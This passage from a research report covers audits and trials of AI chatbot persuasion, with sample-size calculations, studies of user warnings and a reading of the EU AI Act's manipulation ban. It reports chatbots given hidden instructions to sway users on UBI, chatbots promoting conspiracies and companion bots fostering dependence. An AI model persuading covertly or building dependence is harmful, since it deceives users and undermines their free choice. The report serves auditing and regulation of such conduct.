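4. Log exposure. For each session, the auditor records whether the toll came up, which side the chatbot took and how much it wrote. Without such a log, Velez and colleagues could not have known how many people never saw a mention of UBI. The main analysis still includes everyone as assigned.
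5. Follow people after the last session, for example one and three months later, and try equally hard to reach every group.
6. Validate the text classifiers by hand. Two readers label a random sample of messages from each group, including messages the program did not flag. Estimating a specificity of about 90 per cent to within 3 points takes 1.96² × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.03² ≈ 384 messages without the feature.

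It also helps to check beforehand that the chatbot can persuade people. Velez and colleagues found that a single conversation about UBI moved opinions by 0.56 SD with DeepSeek V3.2 and 0.82 SD with Claude Sonnet 5, compared with a conversation about another topic. The small effect after eight weeks was therefore not caused by the models arguing badly.

A one-session trial would be cheaper, but first-session ratings overstate the lasting appeal of warmth, and first-session measures of persuasion could also overstate the lasting effect.

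### Why such a trial could need 90,000 people

The eight-week experiment gives an idea of the sample a realistic trial would need. The covert effect was 0.034 SD, with a standard error of 0.018, based on 2,566 people who answered the final survey. Suppose that changing one dialogue feature halves this effect. The calculation has four steps:

1. The two effects are 0.034 and 0.017 SD, so the difference to detect is 0.017.
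2. Each effect needs its own persuasion and control groups. With 2,566 people for each effect, or 5,132 in all, the standard error of the difference is √(0.018² + 0.018²) ≈ 0.0255.
3. For 80 per cent power, the standard error can be at most 0.017 / 2.8 ≈ 0.0061.
4. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size. The sample therefore has to grow by a factor of (0.0255 / 0.0061)², which is about 17.6 with unrounded figures, and 17.6 × 5,132 ≈ 90,000.

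The trial would need 45,000 people to complete the final survey for each version of the chatbot. Since 81 per cent of participants answered the final survey, the trial would have to start with about 111,000. At the original experiment's recruitment rate, that would mean emailing about 175 million voters.

This number is already much lower because Velez and colleagues measured attitudes beforehand. If they had measured them only at the end, the standard error would have been about 0.039 instead of 0.018, and the same calculation would give more than 400,000 people.

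The auditor could also drop the control groups and compare the two persuasion groups directly, which cuts the sample by three quarters, to about 22,600. This is reasonable for a feature that appears only in arguments, such as fallacies. It is riskier for warmth, which could change people's answers even when the chatbot isn't arguing for anything.

Making sure that people discuss the topic reduces the required sample size the most. The next table repeats the calculation for the other two tests by Velez and colleagues, again assuming that a feature halves the effect. The standard error was 0.037 for the paid discussion of social media (2,922 people) and 0.027 for the overt conversation (1,406 people).

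| Type of persuasion | Full effect (SD) | People needed, with control groups | People needed, without control groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert remarks over eight weeks | 0.034 | 90,000 | 22,600 |
| Paid discussion with a hidden instruction | 0.168 | 17,800 | 4,450 |
| One overt conversation | 0.36 | 1,000 | 250 |

A trial with assigned discussions is less realistic because it can't show how often people would talk about the toll on their own. An auditor can use logs to estimate that separately, without changing anyone's chatbot. Velez and colleagues recommend that future evaluations measure how often persuasive content reaches users as well as how persuasive it is.

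Using several topics per person would reduce the required sample further. If each participant discusses four policies, two with each version of the chatbot, and the answers are independent, the trial needs only about a quarter as many people. This could work for testing the number of factual claims, which a chatbot can change from one policy to the next, but not for testing attachment, because people would carry the bond over to the next topic.

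### Warnings and a truth instruction

One safeguard that researchers have tested is warning users. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) showed some participants a short text before a political conversation, explaining that LLMs may have motives beyond giving accurate information, that people can prompt them to persuade or manipulate, and that they may present only one side. In the first experiment, 1,992 Americans discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1. In the second, 1,216 discussed one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5. The chatbot argued against the person's initial view, or for a randomly chosen side if that view was near the middle.

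The warnings reduced opinion change by 48 per cent (95 per cent interval 37 to 60). In the second experiment, Orchinik and Rand also told some people which side the chatbot would take, but this made no significant difference. General trust in AI fell by 0.8 points out of 100, which could be due to chance.

The reduction of roughly half is less certain than its interval suggests. It averages the percentage reductions for different topics and styles of argument. In points, the warnings reduced opinion change by 2.1, while people without a warning moved by an average of 8.4, which would make the reduction only a quarter. But these two averages weight the topics differently, and the 8.4 is very imprecise (0.5 to 16.3). There was also no neutral conversation for comparison, so some of the movement may have been regression to the mean, which a warning can't prevent. If so, the warnings removed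 a larger share of the actual persuasion.

A warning can also make accurate information less persuasive. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, had 2,144 Americans talk to ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. The researchers told the model to persuade people of the consensus among economists and not to make up evidence. Before the conversation, some participants read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the other party. Others also read about political donations by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and saw a photo of him with a politician from that party.

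Agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4 without any message, by 0.93 after the message about training data, and by 0.86 after the stronger version. The stronger message thus cut persuasion by 28 per cent. It also reduced the share of people who completely reversed their view, from 34.4 to 22.1 per cent. Participants who received the stronger message wrote and argued more. Unlike in Orchinik and Rand's experiments, their trust in AI fell significantly, though only by 0.10 SD.

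DiGiuseppe and Robison also tested a general notice that AI systems can be biased, which had no detectable effect. Their data rule out a reduction of more than about 17 per cent, so this result does differ from Orchinik and Rand's. The wording may explain the difference, because the notice described bias as a flaw that developers try to correct, whereas Orchinik and Rand warned that someone may have told the chatbot to manipulate people. People probably resist more when they recognise an intention to persuade than when they hear that a tool is imperfect.

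This suggests using a specific warning where a chatbot has been given a side to argue, rather than a general disclaimer everywhere. Warnings may also work less well for purchases than for politics. In Salvi and colleagues' shopping experiment, a warning combined with labels on sponsored books did not significantly reduce the chatbot's influence. Both political studies lasted one session, so it is unclear whether people would still notice a warning in the tenth session. A trial could test this by showing the warning before every session, only before the first, or never.

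Costello and colleagues tested instructing a chatbot to use only true arguments, a safeguard that doesn't rely on users being vigilant. The instruction weakened the chatbot's case for conspiracies much more than its case against them. A warning that makes people doubt everything the chatbot writes isn't selective in this way.

### The rules in December 2026

The EU's AI Act has banned harmful manipulation by AI systems since 2 February 2025. According to the European Commission's *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, the ban in Article 5(1)(a) applies only if a case meets four conditions:

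- Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- The techniques aim to distort people's behaviour materially, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- The distorted behaviour causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

Fines can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. According to *Prohibited practices*, from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, the guidelines are not binding because the EU's Court of Justice gives the authoritative interpretation.

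The ban can cover a chatbot that has learned manipulative techniques from its training data or from human feedback, even if nobody intended the manipulation. Persuasion, including appeals to emotion, remains legal as long as the system is open about its objectives and gives relevant and accurate information. Occasional false statements don't normally count as deception if the provider has warned users and taken precautions. The European Commission cites consumer cases in which accurate information was misleading because of how a company presented it, so paltering could count as deception even though a claim-by-claim fact-check misses it.

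The covert UBI assistant would plausibly meet the condition on techniques, because it hid its aim, but probably not the conditions on distortion and harm. The guidelines mainly concern physical, psychological, financial and economic harm. They treat the number of people affected as relevant, but also require the effect on each individual to be material and significant. A chatbot that shifted ten million people's opinions by 0.034 SD could affect a close election without significantly harming any one of them, so the ban is poorly suited to this kind of influence.

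The legal rule fits warm companion chatbots better. One of the Commission's examples is a companion app whose emotional cues make users dependent and may lead to suicidal behaviour. Under the guidelines, psychological harm can build up over time, so repeated interaction also matters legally. But attachment alone is not enough for the rule to apply. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, relationship-seeking chatbots increased separation distress but did not measurably harm people's emotional health within a month.

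Other EU rules require providers to design chatbots so that people know they are talking to an AI. These transparency duties, set out in Article 50, have applied since 2 August 2026, according to the law firm Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. The Commission adopted its final guidelines on them on 20 July, the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) reports. This disclosure does not tell users what the chatbot is meant to achieve. An AI label made no significant difference to persuasion in Boissin and colleagues' study, whereas Orchinik and Rand's warning about motives did.

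In July 2026, the EU added two paragraphs to its list of banned AI practices, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*. The new ban covers sexual content made without consent and child abuse material, not persuasion, and took effect on 2 December, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). Euronews' *EU to blacklist ten online design 'traps', leaked draft shows* (2026) describes a further draft proposal to blacklist ten manipulative online design practices.

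Developers of the most capable models can also sign the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, those who sign its safety chapter must always assess four risks: harmful manipulation, loss of control, cyberattacks, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. If a risk is unacceptable, they must reduce it and assess it again. How to assess manipulation still seems unsettled. A taskforce of signatories discussed how to identify harmful scenarios, according to the CADE Project's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*.

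AI companies have set different policies on persuasion. In April 2025, OpenAI removed it from the risks tracked by its Preparedness Framework, leaving it to other policies such as limits on political campaigning. That September, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, covering models that people could misuse to substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings. A company needs evidence about how people respond to a model to apply a capability threshold, and has to monitor its customers to enforce usage rules.

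### Which features audits and rules can detect

The table compares what an audit of the text could find with what the EU's ban on manipulation might cover. The last column is an interpretation of the guidelines. In every case, the ban also requires material distortion and significant harm.

| Dialogue feature | Audit of the text | EU ban on manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| Number of factual claims | Programs count them well | Not by itself |
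| False or misleading claims | Fact-checks find false claims, but often miss misleading selections of true ones | Yes, if deceptive |
| Fallacies | Current classifiers are unreliable | Only if they deceive or manipulate |
| Emotional wording | Programs count words, but not whether the emotion fits the facts | Only if it exploits weaknesses |
| Warmth | Raters can compare versions | Yes, if it makes users dependent |
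| Personalisation | Requires several test accounts | Yes, if it exploits personal data or weaknesses |
| Covert intent | Repeated prompts can reveal it | Yes, if it undermines free choice |

Asking users whether they like a chatbot would be a poor way to detect any of these features. In Costello and colleagues' experiments, people whose chatbot had promoted a conspiracy theory found it more informative and collaborative, and reported more trust in AI, than people whose chatbot had debunked one. A company choosing between the two chatbots by user ratings would pick the one that misled people.

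Asking users whether the chatbot was trying to persuade them might work better than measuring changes in their opinions. In the eight-week experiment, the hidden instruction raised agreement that the chatbot was trying to persuade them by 0.128 SD, almost four times its effect on opinions about UBI. At that experiment's precision, an auditor would need about 2,100 people for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the increase in suspicion, and about 5,600 for the change in opinion. Auditors can also use the question without knowing the topic of the hidden instruction, as long as they have a comparison group whose chatbot doesn't have one.
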